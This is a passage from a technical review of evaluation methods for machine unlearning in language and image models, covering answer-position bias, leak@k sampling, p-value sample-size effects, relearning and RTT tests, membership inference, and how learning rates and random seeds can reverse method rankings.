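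Multiple-choice scoring also can't record a refusal if the rule picks the highest-scoring of four letters. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with NPO scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions, which looks like guessing. When they added a fifth option, E, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. Putting the refusal under other letters would show whether the model preferred the refusal itself or the letter E.

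A preference for a letter is a form of *answer-position bias*, and it can decide the score when an update has flattened the differences between the options. Suppose a damaged model always answers D:

| Position of the correct answers in 100 questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25 under each letter | 0.25 |
| 40 under D | 0.40 |
| All under D | 1.00 |
| All under A | 0.00 |

The model is the same in every row. If a second damaged model always answers A, which of the two scores higher depends entirely on the answer key. Khan and colleagues found that their collapsed Qwen models gave nearly constant output distributions, so those models' scores are vulnerable to this problem. An experimenter can remove the effect by asking each question four times, with the correct answer in each position once. A model that always gives the same letter then scores exactly 0.25.

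### One answer or many

A language model's reply also depends on *decoding*, the procedure that picks each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same reply to a prompt every time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated sampling may produce a reply that greedy decoding never gives.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with *leak@k*, the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled replies:

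leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Here S is a reply's score for matching the forgotten answer, from 0 to 1. If each reply either leaks the answer or doesn't, and leaks it with probability p, this becomes

leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.02, the chance of at least one leak is 0.02 with one reply, 0.18 with ten and 0.92 with 128.

An experimenter could draw exactly k replies and keep the highest score, but the result would vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw n = 200 replies to each question and average over every possible subset of size k. If c of the n replies leak, the estimate is

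1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. With four leaks in 200 replies and k = 50, the estimate is 0.69.

They applied this to Llama-3.2-1B models on TOFU, using entailment to score the replies. The last two columns give each model's distance from the retrained reference:

| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Distance at k = 1 | Distance at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
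| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.119 | 0.264 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.092 | 0.213 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.037 | 0.123 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 | 0.120 | 0.020 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.168 | 0.581 |

The retrained reference never saw the forget set, but the metric still counts 62% of the answers as leaked in 128 attempts. Much of what the metric counts as leakage must therefore be guessing. In an example from MUSE, one question is which number replaced bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 replies.

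Reisizadeh and colleagues report that methods almost always keep the same order as k changes. If lower is better, that is nearly true here, since only BLUR-NPO and LoUK swap places between k = 1 and k = 128. But if the goal is to match retraining, LoUK moves from fourth of the five methods to first, and NPO from first to third. RULE, the method proposed in the same study, searches for leaking replies during training and adds them to the forget set. It is the best of the five at preventing disclosure and the furthest from the reference at both values of k.

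These reversals can occur even when the scoring is sound. Suppose model X leaks the answer half the time on 10% of the questions and never on the rest, while model Y leaks it 2% of the time on every question. With one reply per question, X is expected to leak on 5% of the questions and Y on 2%. With 128 replies per question, X is expected to leak at least once on about 10% of them and Y on about 92%. The order reverses because X's leakage is concentrated in a few questions while Y's is spread over all of them, which is a real difference between the models.

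Greedy decoding shows the model's default answer, while leak@128 shows whether the supposedly forgotten answer would turn up if a user asked 128 times. A developer worried about verbatim copying or dangerous instructions has reason to care about leak@128, since one bad reply can be enough to do harm. For a private fact such as a birthplace, the risk also depends on whether the user can recognise the right answer among conflicting replies.

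The result also depends on the sampling settings. *Top-p* sampling draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. At p = 0.2, the most probable token is the only candidate whenever it has a probability of at least 0.2, so 128 replies may be nearly identical. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage on TOFU hardly rose with k at this setting, even at a high *temperature*, which makes the token probabilities more equal. Two studies of the same model could therefore correctly report very different values of leak@128. A claim that the model "leaks" is incomplete without the settings and the reference model's own score.

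### The p-value problem

TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, so it depends on the number of forget questions as well as on the difference between the models. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation:

forget quality ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D_KS²)

Here n is the number of forget questions and D_KS is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (a different quantity from the operating-point distance D). With D_KS fixed at 0.2, the full formula behind this approximation gives:

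| Forget questions | Forget quality | Smallest D_KS that gives p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

TOFU's three forget sets have 40, 200 and 400 questions. An unlearned model that differs from the reference by the same amount on all three would appear to pass on the smallest and fail badly on the others. A researcher might conclude that unlearning gets harder as the forget set grows, even though only the power of the test has changed. On the smallest set, forget quality may also seem to conflict with activation distance because the test can't detect a difference that activation distance shows clearly.

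Sample size doesn't affect the ranking of methods tested on the same forget set. For a fixed n, forget quality always falls as D_KS rises, so the two measures rank the methods identically. Sample size becomes a problem when researchers compare p-values across forget sets or treat a high p-value as proof of success. *GUARD* (2025), for example, describes a higher p-value as support for the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical. But with few questions, the test will often miss a large difference. *TULIP* (2026) computes forget quality on a forget set of only 20 question-answer pairs about one sales contract.

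Maini and colleagues ran a useful control. They compared pairs of models retrained on different retain sets, using only forget questions that neither model had seen. The test gave values between 0.77 and 0.99, so it did not falsely distinguish these models. This doesn't show that the test would detect a model that had kept some of the forget set.

The score also depends on how researchers compute the truth ratio. *GUARD* takes the geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities, while Maini and colleagues take the ordinary average. If two wrong answers have length-adjusted probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and the paraphrased correct answer has 0.2, the ratio is 1.00 by the first formula and 1.25 by the second. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality changes significantly depending on whether the original answer or its paraphrase is used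 as the correct one. Publishing D_KS and n alongside the p-value would remove the confusion about sample size, but two papers' values would still be comparable only if both computed the truth ratio the same way.

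## Can a test for hidden knowledge mislead?

Even with a sound scoring rule, forget accuracy covers only the questions in the test. A model may fail them all and still retain the facts. To check for this, researchers can train the model a little further to see whether the answers return, look for traces of the forget set in its output probabilities, or ask for the same facts indirectly. If such a test finds knowledge in a model with low forget accuracy, the result is not conclusive, because the test itself may have introduced that knowledge. These tests can also miss knowledge that the model has.

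### Relearning tests

In a *relearning test*, the experimenter briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model on a few examples, then measures its forget accuracy again. If accuracy returns quickly, unlearning probably only blocked the answers, because a model that had lost the facts would have to learn them from scratch.

Feng and colleagues cite an earlier result from Jakub Łucki and colleagues, in which RMU had reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Further training on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and another method, LLMU, and found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore the original performance.

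Doshi and Stickland also found that simple rewording of the questions, or five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy can only rise that much if it starts below 10%, well under the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Part of the rise may therefore only mean that the model has started choosing an option again.

### Teaching the answers by accident

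Feng and colleagues object that a relearning test may teach the model the facts it is meant to reveal. They tested this on TOFU, where facts about one invented author should not help with questions about another. They made a multiple-choice version with ten questions on each of the 200 authors, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although Phi-1.5 had no forgotten knowledge to recover.

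They attribute the rise to *spurious correlations*, patterns that let a model find the right answer without knowing anything about the author. For example, if correct options tend to be longer than wrong ones, a model can learn to pick the longest. Another possible explanation is that Phi-1.5 got better at answering in the required format. A random split by question could also explain the rise, because each author has ten questions and the same author would appear in both the training and the held-out questions. Any of these would raise accuracy even in a model with no hidden knowledge to recover.

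An experimenter can measure the effect by giving the same extra training to a model that never saw the forget set. If the unlearned model's score rises from 0.30 to 0.55 and the other model's rises from 0.30 to 0.45, only 0.10 of the unlearned model's 0.25 rise is evidence of hidden knowledge.

The objection is stronger against relearning tests that use hundreds of examples in the same format as the final questions than against the five-example result. Five examples seem too few to teach patterns that would add 32 points to the score, and the smallest training set in the Phi-1.5 experiment had 100 questions.

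Feng and colleagues make the same objection to tests that use an optimised prompt. In these tests, an automated search looks for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to answer correctly when it comes before a question. Łucki and colleagues ran this search on fewer than ten sample questions. With the resulting 100-token string, an unlearned model got nearly 55% of almost 1,300 WMDP biology questions right. Feng and colleagues compare how much information the string could hold with how much the correct answers contain:

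string: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The 32,000 is roughly the size of the model's vocabulary. By this estimate, the string has room for all the correct answers. The second figure is actually too high, because a model needs no information to get 25% right by guessing. If the correct letters are evenly distributed, the minimum for 55% accuracy is

2 + 0.55 × log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 × log₂(0.45 ÷ 3) = 0.29 bits per question

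or about 380 bits in total.

But the string may not contain the answers, even though it is long enough to hold them. The search used the correct letters for fewer than ten questions, which amount to less than 20 bits, and it had no obvious way to learn the other answers. It also used the original model's internal representations, but only on those same questions.

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimise a string on that model. When they put the string before questions to the ordinary Llama model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The ordinary model had not undergone unlearning, so an optimised string can add about 14 points even when there is no suppressed knowledge to release. The string may have carried information about the answers, as Feng and colleagues suggest, or it may have helped the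 model use what it already knew. Testing a string optimised on the ordinary model would help to separate these explanations.

Relearning tests can also miss knowledge. Feng and colleagues used NPO to unlearn multiple-choice questions from one model and RMU to unlearn running text from another. They then retrained each model on retain-set material in both formats. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An experimenter who uses the other format and stops early could wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

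Feng and colleagues propose two principles. *Minimal information injection* means a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and researchers should report how much they allowed. Feng and colleagues admit that their own measures of this, such as counting bits, are rough. *Downstream task awareness* means a test should cover the ways people will use the model, since results vary between tasks. With an optimised string, for instance, accuracy on the biology questions was 53.9% when the model chose a letter but 26.3% when it wrote the answer out.

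### Retraining on independent facts

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) had already used a design that largely answers the first objection. They retrained models only on facts that carry almost no information about the facts they tested.

They start from a definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not depend in any predictable way on which year is correct. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if and only if

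I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this directly for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a procedure called *retraining on T* (RTT):

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, and split them at random into a large group T and a small group V.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them, written as plain sentences.
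3. Retrain the unlearned model on T, now written as multiple-choice questions with the correct answers.
4. Test the model on V.
5. Retrain and test the original model in the same way, and divide the first accuracy on V by the second. The result is the *recovery rate*.

Since the unlearning method treated T and V alike, retraining that removes a block on T may also remove it on V. T doesn't reveal the answers in V, so if the model gets more of V right than it would by guessing, the extra correct answers must come from knowledge already in its weights.

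Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B and five groups of 157 questions, four for T and one for V. Three of their datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from separate subject areas, and a reduced WMDP. To make the WMDP questions independent, they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, which cut the number from 3,260 to 785. The fourth contained the birth years of invented people, which they taught the model by fine-tuning.

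In unlearning runs that reduced retain accuracy by at most 5%, the recovery rate on the pretrained facts was at least 88% for RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. On the invented birth years, the rate in these runs was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods.

Because a model can guess, its recovery rate stays above zero even after complete removal. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birth years, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. Such a model would be expected to score somewhat above the 25% guessing rate because they took the best result from several learning rates and epochs. If the original model answers nearly all of these questions correctly, a recovery rate a little above 30% could mean that nothing was left to recover.

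The Phi-1.5 experiment shows why this control is needed. It isn't available for the pretrained facts, so a shared pattern could have helped there, but the pattern would have to be strong. If the original model scored 0.80, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 0.70, and patterns alone would have to raise accuracy to that level from 0.25, the score expected from guessing.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can find knowledge a model still has. They taught a model the invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers, reaching 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Forget accuracy dropped to 35%, and RTT raised it to 83%.

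In another run, RMU was strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25%. Accuracy on the unlearned dates was still high after RTT, which suggests that even a collapsed model can still contain facts it no longer outputs.

Failure to recover a fact is weaker evidence that the model has lost it. Deeb and Roger expect RTT to fail if a model hides each fact in a different place, because removing the block on one would not affect the others. RTT also needs independent facts, so it can't test whether a model has lost a general ability such as coding. The low recovery rates fit the finding by Chew and colleagues that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove, but they come from a single dataset of fine-tuned facts, which can't show how general the difference is.

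That dataset also shows how easily such a result can change. An earlier version accidentally repeated a few names with different birth years, and RTT recovered the information when that version was used. After a peer reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them with unique names, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. It isn't obvious why a few duplicates mattered so much, since the conflicting years did not reveal the tested answers.

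### Membership inference

A membership attack may fail because it is too weak. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a *population attack*, which applies one rule to every example, from a *per-example attack*, which builds a separate rule for each.

Suppose models that never saw a certain easy picture give its correct label a probability of 0.90, and models that never saw a certain hard picture give its correct label 0.30. A model that has learned and then unlearned both pictures gives 0.95 and 0.35. Across thousands of pictures of varying difficulty, no single probability threshold can reliably detect a shift of 0.05. But an attacker who knows that models trained without the hard picture almost always give it between 0.29 and 0.31 will immediately see that 0.35 is unusually high.

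To find these normal ranges, Hayes and colleagues trained many image classifiers. For each picture, they had 128 models that had learned and then unlearned it, and 128 that had never seen it. They fitted a bell curve to each group's confidence scores, then checked which curve better matched the score of the model under attack. The unlearned and unseen pictures came from the same class, so the attacker couldn't succeed just by recognising the subject.

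Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks close to the 50% expected from guessing. The per-example attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population attack's. For example, if the population attack scored 54%, the per-example attack would score between 58% and 62%.

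However, both attacks rank the unlearning methods similarly, so a population attack may be good enough to compare methods even when it badly underestimates how much each one leaks.

Hayes and colleagues also tested the language model PaLM 2, which they had fine-tuned on planted private details, false statements and random strings. The per-example attack's accuracy stayed at 80% or above for the private details and false statements. For the random strings, its accuracy was lowest after two epochs of one unlearning method, then returned to its pre-unlearning level by the tenth because the model's error on these strings had become abnormally large.

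Per-example attacks take a lot of computation because they need many extra models. They can also miss leakage if an unlearning method produces confidence scores that don't follow a bell curve.

A successful attack can also mislead. The attacker may detect only a difference in topic or date, or the comparison examples may come from the retain set. In the first version of the study by Khan and colleagues, the attacker used the model's confidence to separate forget questions from retain questions. An ideal unlearned model resembles one trained only on the retain questions, so the attacker should be able to tell the two groups apart. The original model was trained on both, so it should show similar confidence on both. Counting a lower attack score as better therefore rewards an unlearned model for staying like the original.

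The rebuilt study reports the membership advantage of the retrained reference, which works as a control:

| Model and dataset | Original model | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA, MMBench | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Qwen, MMBench | 0.04 | 0.13 |

If a lower advantage means more forgetting, as is usually assumed, the original models had forgotten more than the references, which never saw the forget set. The advantage ignores direction, so the reference's 0.19 shows only that the attacker could separate the two groups of questions, not that the forget questions looked like training data. If the forget questions were compared with retain questions, the original model would score lower than the reference. If they were compared with unseen questions, that result would be surprising, because the original model had memorised the forget set and should have scored higher.

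The membership advantage was also an unreliable guide to D, the operating-point distance from the reference. Its correlation with D ranged from −0.41 to +0.30 across the five settings. Khan and colleagues limit this conclusion to the one confidence-based attack they ran and note that per-example attacks may behave differently.

### Indirect questions

The first version of Khan and colleagues' paper also included a pilot test of whether models would reveal facts indirectly. It covered 24 cases from MMUBench in which a model had failed the direct question, six after unlearning with gradient ascent and 18 after unlearning with SalUn. For each case, they tried a reworded question, an indirect question that depends on the fact, and a *negation*, which asks whether a wrong answer is correct. They counted 23 of the 24 cases as leaks and concluded that low forget accuracy reflected suppression of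 knowledge rather than its removal.

The number is impossible to interpret without the same questions put to the retrained reference. The negations are the clearest problem. If a model confidently says that a certain wrong city is not someone's birthplace, the pilot takes this as a sign that it knows the right one. But a model that has never heard of the person could also say no, since almost any city would be wrong. Here is how three models would answer:

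| Model | Is the wrong city the birthplace? | Is the right city the birthplace? |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the birthplace | No | Yes |
| Says no to everything | No | No |
| Says yes to everything | Yes | Yes |

Asking only about the wrong city can't distinguish the first two models. The pilot reports that negations recovered the answer every time, but a model that habitually says no would produce the same result. Asking about right and wrong answers equally often would expose the habit. The reference model would still be necessary, because it might work out some answers from the picture or general knowledge.

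Trying several questions makes the problem worse if one success counts as a leak. Suppose that the reference would pass the reworded question 20% of the time, the indirect one 20% and the negation 90%. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.94

so the reference would appear to leak in 22 or 23 of 24 cases without ever having seen the facts. The pilot's own figures don't quite fit this counting rule, because negations that always succeeded would have made all 24 cases leaks.

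It is also unclear whether unlearning suppressed these answers at all. With seed 42, even models given only retain-set fine-tuning missed about as many MMUBench forget questions as models unlearned with the other methods, so the original model may have missed the same few. The sample is also small. Gradient ascent contributed two cases per seed and SalUn six, so if the models missed the same questions with each seed, the 24 cases contain at most eight different questions.

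Indirect questions can also miss knowledge, since an experimenter can only try a limited number of them. Without a control, a modest recovery rate can also look like hidden knowledge. In the rebuilt study, when unlearned LLaVA models failed an MMBench forget question in its original order, they answered it correctly in every reordered version 13% of the time. The retrained reference, which had never trained on any of these questions, did so 26% of the time, or for about five of the 19 questions it had failed.

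## Do rankings reverse because of update strength or chance?

Every unlearning method has settings that control how much it changes the model, and an experimenter comparing two methods can try only a few of these settings. The methods may rank in the opposite order at another setting or with another random seed, even if the questions and the scorer are sound.

### The learning rate as a dose

The learning rate controls how strongly unlearning changes the model. A rate that is too low leaves the original model almost unchanged, while one that is too high pushes forget accuracy below that of the retrained reference and destroys performance on the retain set.

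In the rebuilt study by Khan and colleagues, most models barely differed from the original at the lowest of the three learning rates (0.00001), and their forget accuracy stayed above the reference's. At 0.0001, every method except retain-only fine-tuning lowered forget accuracy below the reference's, and retain accuracy also fell. The models with the lowest D (the operating-point distance from the reference) generally came from intermediate update strengths.

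For LLaVA, Khan and colleagues ranked the six methods by forget accuracy and by D, counting lower as better for both:

| Learning rate | Tau on MMBench | Tau on ScienceQA | Lowest D on MMBench | Lowest D on ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | +0.87 | +0.96 | SalUn | Random labels and SalUn (tie) |
| 0.0001 | −1.00 | −0.87 | Retain-only fine-tuning | Retain-only fine-tuning |

At the middle rate, gradient difference had the lowest D on both datasets.

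Much of this reversal follows from how D is defined, because D falls as forget accuracy approaches the reference's value and rises again below it. The experiment shows where the models lie relative to that value at each dose. The high taus at the lowest rate also don't show that either ranking would stay the same if the experiment were repeated, because both rankings use the same measured forget accuracy and so share its errors.

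Random labels had the lowest forget accuracy at all three rates, so a study that reported only that metric would have ranked it first every time. But at the highest rate, it had the worst D on MMBench, 1.49. The reference scores 0.81 on the forget set and 0.96 on the retain set, so the model's two accuracies add up to only 0.28, compared with about 0.50 for guessing among four options.

The rankings by D at the lowest and highest rates also conflict, with a tau of −0.60 on MMBench and −0.55 on ScienceQA. Two unrelated rankings of six methods would give a tau of −0.60 or lower about 7% of the time. These correlations are a good reason not to predict a method's rank at one rate from its rank at another, but they are weaker evidence that the order systematically reverses.

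Two methods with the same learning rate don't necessarily have the same update strength either. Khan and colleagues trained for one epoch in batches of two. If an epoch is one pass through the data that a method uses, gradient ascent took 50 steps through the 100 forget questions, while retain-only fine-tuning took 450 steps through the 900 retain questions. The effect of a learning rate also depends on the model. Random labels and SalUn already made the Qwen model collapse at the lowest rate, with forget and retain accuracy both near 0.5.

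### Healthy and collapsed models

Khan and colleagues call a model *collapsed* if its retain accuracy is below 0.70 and *healthy* otherwise. The relation between forget accuracy and D depends on which models the analysis includes:

| Models | Number | Spearman's rho between forget accuracy and D |
|---|---|---|
| All | 234 | −0.51 |
| Healthy | 170 | +0.47 |
| Collapsed | 64 | −0.88 to −0.99, depending on the setting |

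The first two values combine the correlations from the five model-dataset settings. Lower forget accuracy correlates with a greater distance from the reference across all the models, but with a smaller distance among the healthy ones.

This is a form of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when a researcher combines them. Here is an invented example in which the reference has a forget accuracy of 0.80 and a retain accuracy of 0.95:

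| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Healthy 2 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Healthy 3 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Collapsed 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Collapsed 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Collapsed 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

Among the three healthy models, D falls as forget accuracy falls, so rho is +1. Across all six models, rho is −0.77, because the collapsed models have the lowest forget accuracies and the highest distances. Without the two most damaged models, rho would be −0.20. An experimenter can therefore change the correlation just by trying fewer high learning rates.

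In the strictest form of the paradox, the trend in every group is the opposite of the overall trend. Here, the trend reverses only among the healthy models.

The correlation among healthy models stayed positive when Khan and colleagues moved the retain-accuracy threshold between 0.60 and 0.80, with a combined rho of +0.37 to +0.77. The correlation is less certain in individual settings, since the confidence interval excluded zero in only two of the five.

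This result is again partly arithmetic. Excluding collapsed models removes most of the variation in retain accuracy, so D mainly measures the gap in forget accuracy. Most healthy models still have higher forget accuracy than the reference, so lowering it brings them closer to the reference. When a stricter filter kept only models within 0.10 of the reference's retain accuracy, rho rose to +0.89, a relationship Khan and colleagues call close to mechanical.

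Lower forget accuracy should therefore be treated as better only when the model hasn't collapsed and its forget accuracy hasn't fallen below the reference's. Researchers can't tell whether either has happened from the model's forget accuracy alone.

### Activation distance among healthy models

Excluding the collapsed models leaves one disagreement between the metrics. Among healthy models, lower forget accuracy still goes with greater activation distance from the reference (rho = −0.57, confidence interval −0.66 to −0.45) and greater output divergence (rho = −0.66). The sign was the same in all five settings. Most of these models approached the reference's accuracy while their activations and predictions on the forget set moved away from the reference's.

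Khan and colleagues warn that the size of the edit may explain part of this. Every method starts from the original model, which is already some distance from the reference. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of the reference. If the original model is 3 units from the reference and an update moves it r units in such a direction, the new distance is

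√(3² + r²)

which is 3.2 for r = 1 and 5 for r = 4. Larger updates usually lower forget accuracy too.

To examine this, Khan and colleagues compared only models with the same learning rate. At the middle rate, the association remained, at −0.51 for activation distance and −0.81 for output divergence. At the other two rates, it was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against the association because models at the lowest rate hardly differ from one another and fewer healthy models are left at the highest. The result at the middle rate doesn't rule out edit size as the explanation, since methods with the same learning rate can still make edits of different sizes. Comparing models whose activations had moved equally far from the original model's would test this more directly.

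### Tuning each method separately

Khan and colleagues tested every method at the same three learning rates. Chew and colleagues showed that when methods share a single learning rate, the choice of rate can decide which method scores higher. They compared RMU with KL Min, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. They scored each method on held-out questions by subtracting its average forget-set result from its average retain-set result. With LLaVA, RMU scored clearly higher at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, but KL Min scored much higher at 0.00005.

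They therefore tuned the settings for each method separately, using only the training questions. On LLaVA, the selected learning rates ranged from 0.000001 for gradient ascent to 0.0002 for the refusal method IDK, so no shared rate could suit both.

After this search, the held-out scores for KL Min and RMU work out as follows:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| KL Min | 34.0 | 0.6 |
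| RMU | 17.9 | 31.3 |

KL Min beats RMU on LLaVA, where the search selected a learning rate of 0.00005 for both. RMU beats KL Min on Qwen, but KL Min's updates may have been too weak there, since the search selected the highest rate available to it, 0.00002. On each model, six of the eight methods with a learning rate ended up with one at the end of their search range, so a wider search could change the ranking.

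The rule for choosing the best setting matters too. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that this rule can itself change the ranking, and tries settings across the whole range, from those that barely alter the model to those that reach the target level of forgetting. Suppose again that the reference scores 0.80 on the forget set and 0.95 on the retain set, and that one method offers two settings:

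| Setting | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Retain minus forget | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Strong | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Chew and colleagues' rule would lead to the strong setting, while a rule based on D would lead to the mild one. They could not have used D, because there is no retrained reference model for knowledge learned in pretraining. Even on TOFU, Dorna and colleagues avoid privacy scores during tuning because those scores require a retrained model.

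In the largest search, on image classification, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024, *Deep Unlearn*) tested 18 methods on nine combinations of dataset and model. For each method and combination, they ran three searches of 100 trials each, then applied the best settings to ten original models trained from different random starting weights. They scored settings by how closely the resulting model matched the retrained model's accuracies and how well it resisted a membership attack.

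Many papers use retain-only fine-tuning and gradient ascent as baselines that a new method should beat. Cadet and colleagues sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups by how closely their accuracies matched the retrained model's. Fine-tuning was in the best group in eight of the nine combinations. Gradient ascent was in the worst group in seven, despite having the same number of trials. A badly chosen update strength is therefore unlikely to explain gradient ascent's poor results, at least within the range they searched.

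These results show what each method can do when the experimenter already has the retrained model as a target. A developer who needs unlearning because retraining is too expensive would have to choose the update strength without that model.

### Chance in the questions and the search

Khan and colleagues estimate that the difference between two accuracies on 100 forget questions has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05. This error matters more at low doses. Leaving LLaVA unchanged on MMBench gives D = 0.19, so methods that barely alter the model can differ only slightly, and different results on a few questions can swap their ranks. At the highest rate, where D reaches 1.49, sampling error is much less likely to change the order of methods whose scores are far apart.

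Ranks also don't show how close the results are. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, using the small network ResNet-18, four of the methods Cadet and colleagues tested deviated from the retrained model's accuracies by a total of 0.04 to 0.07, while gradient ascent deviated by 1.61. The order of these four might easily change, which is why Cadet and colleagues grouped methods with similar scores.

Searching for the best setting adds another kind of error. If 100 settings are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the best score will be about 2.5 standard errors too favourable on average. With a standard error of 0.04, that is a bias of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for a method with only three settings. The method with more settings would therefore tend to win even if the two were equally good. The bias is usually smaller in practice because settings tested on the same questions do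 not have independent errors. Trying the same number of settings for each method helps, as does retesting the chosen setting with new questions and seeds.

### Training seeds and unlearning seeds

An *unlearning seed* controls the randomness in the unlearning run, such as the order of the examples, while a *training seed* controls the randomness in training the original model. Khan and colleagues used up to three unlearning seeds but trained only one original model and one reference for each setting.

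Runs that differ only in their unlearning seed can be very similar. If three such runs correlate at 0.9, then 54 models provide about as much information as

54 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.9) = 19

independent ones. Khan and colleagues' confidence intervals allow for this, but they still leave out the variation between original models and between references, because the experiment contained only one of each.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, measured how much this variation matters. They trained ResNet-18 on two versions of CIFAR-100 with 75 training seeds, then ran each unlearning method with ten unlearning seeds on every original model. If an experimenter averages a metric over I original models, with J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average is

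σ²_train ÷ I + σ²_unlearn ÷ (I × J)

where the two σ² terms are the variances due to the training seed and the unlearning seed. Increasing J shrinks only the second term.

Take UNSIR, a method that uses generated noise to make a classifier forget a whole class. On average, its forget accuracy had a training variance of 38.6 and an unlearning variance of 22.9, in squared percentage points. The formula then gives these standard errors:

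| Original models | Unlearning runs on each | Standard error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 |

Most of the methods in the study varied more with the training seed than with the unlearning seed, so ten unlearning runs on one original model reveal much less about a method than one run on each of ten models. Random labelling was one of the exceptions when it was used to remove a sub-class, with an unlearning variance of 43.4 and a training variance of 7.2.

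Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. It is deterministic when implemented correctly, so repeated runs on one original model would give identical results. Across training seeds, however, the standard deviation of SSD's forget accuracy was about 21 points.

That figure may partly reflect a poorly chosen update strength. Lanyon and colleagues had corrected an error in SSD's published code but kept the old settings. Before the correction, the standard deviation was only about 0.3 points. With the corrected code, the same settings may have made the update strong enough for some original models but too weak for others.

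Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small test on language models, with five training seeds and one unlearning run for each. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU and applied several methods to its smallest forget set. For some methods, including gradient ascent, forget quality covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Forget quality is a p-value that falls steeply as the two distributions move apart, which exaggerates this spread. With only one unlearning run per model, the test also can't separate the effects of the training seed from those of the unlearning seed. Fine-tuning each new original model took only about ten minutes, so time is a poor reason to use just one original model in experiments of this size.

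Random variation between runs can also grow with update strength. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), confidence intervals over four seeds were narrow during the first few unlearning steps and then steadily widened. A single run may therefore be fairly representative early in unlearning but misleading later. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tests 100 settings per method with five seeds each, a design that can detect whether variation between seeds changes with update strength.

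### Is a reversal at another dose an artefact?

Suppose two methods have these values of D:

| Method | D at a learning rate of 0.00003 | D at a learning rate of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 |

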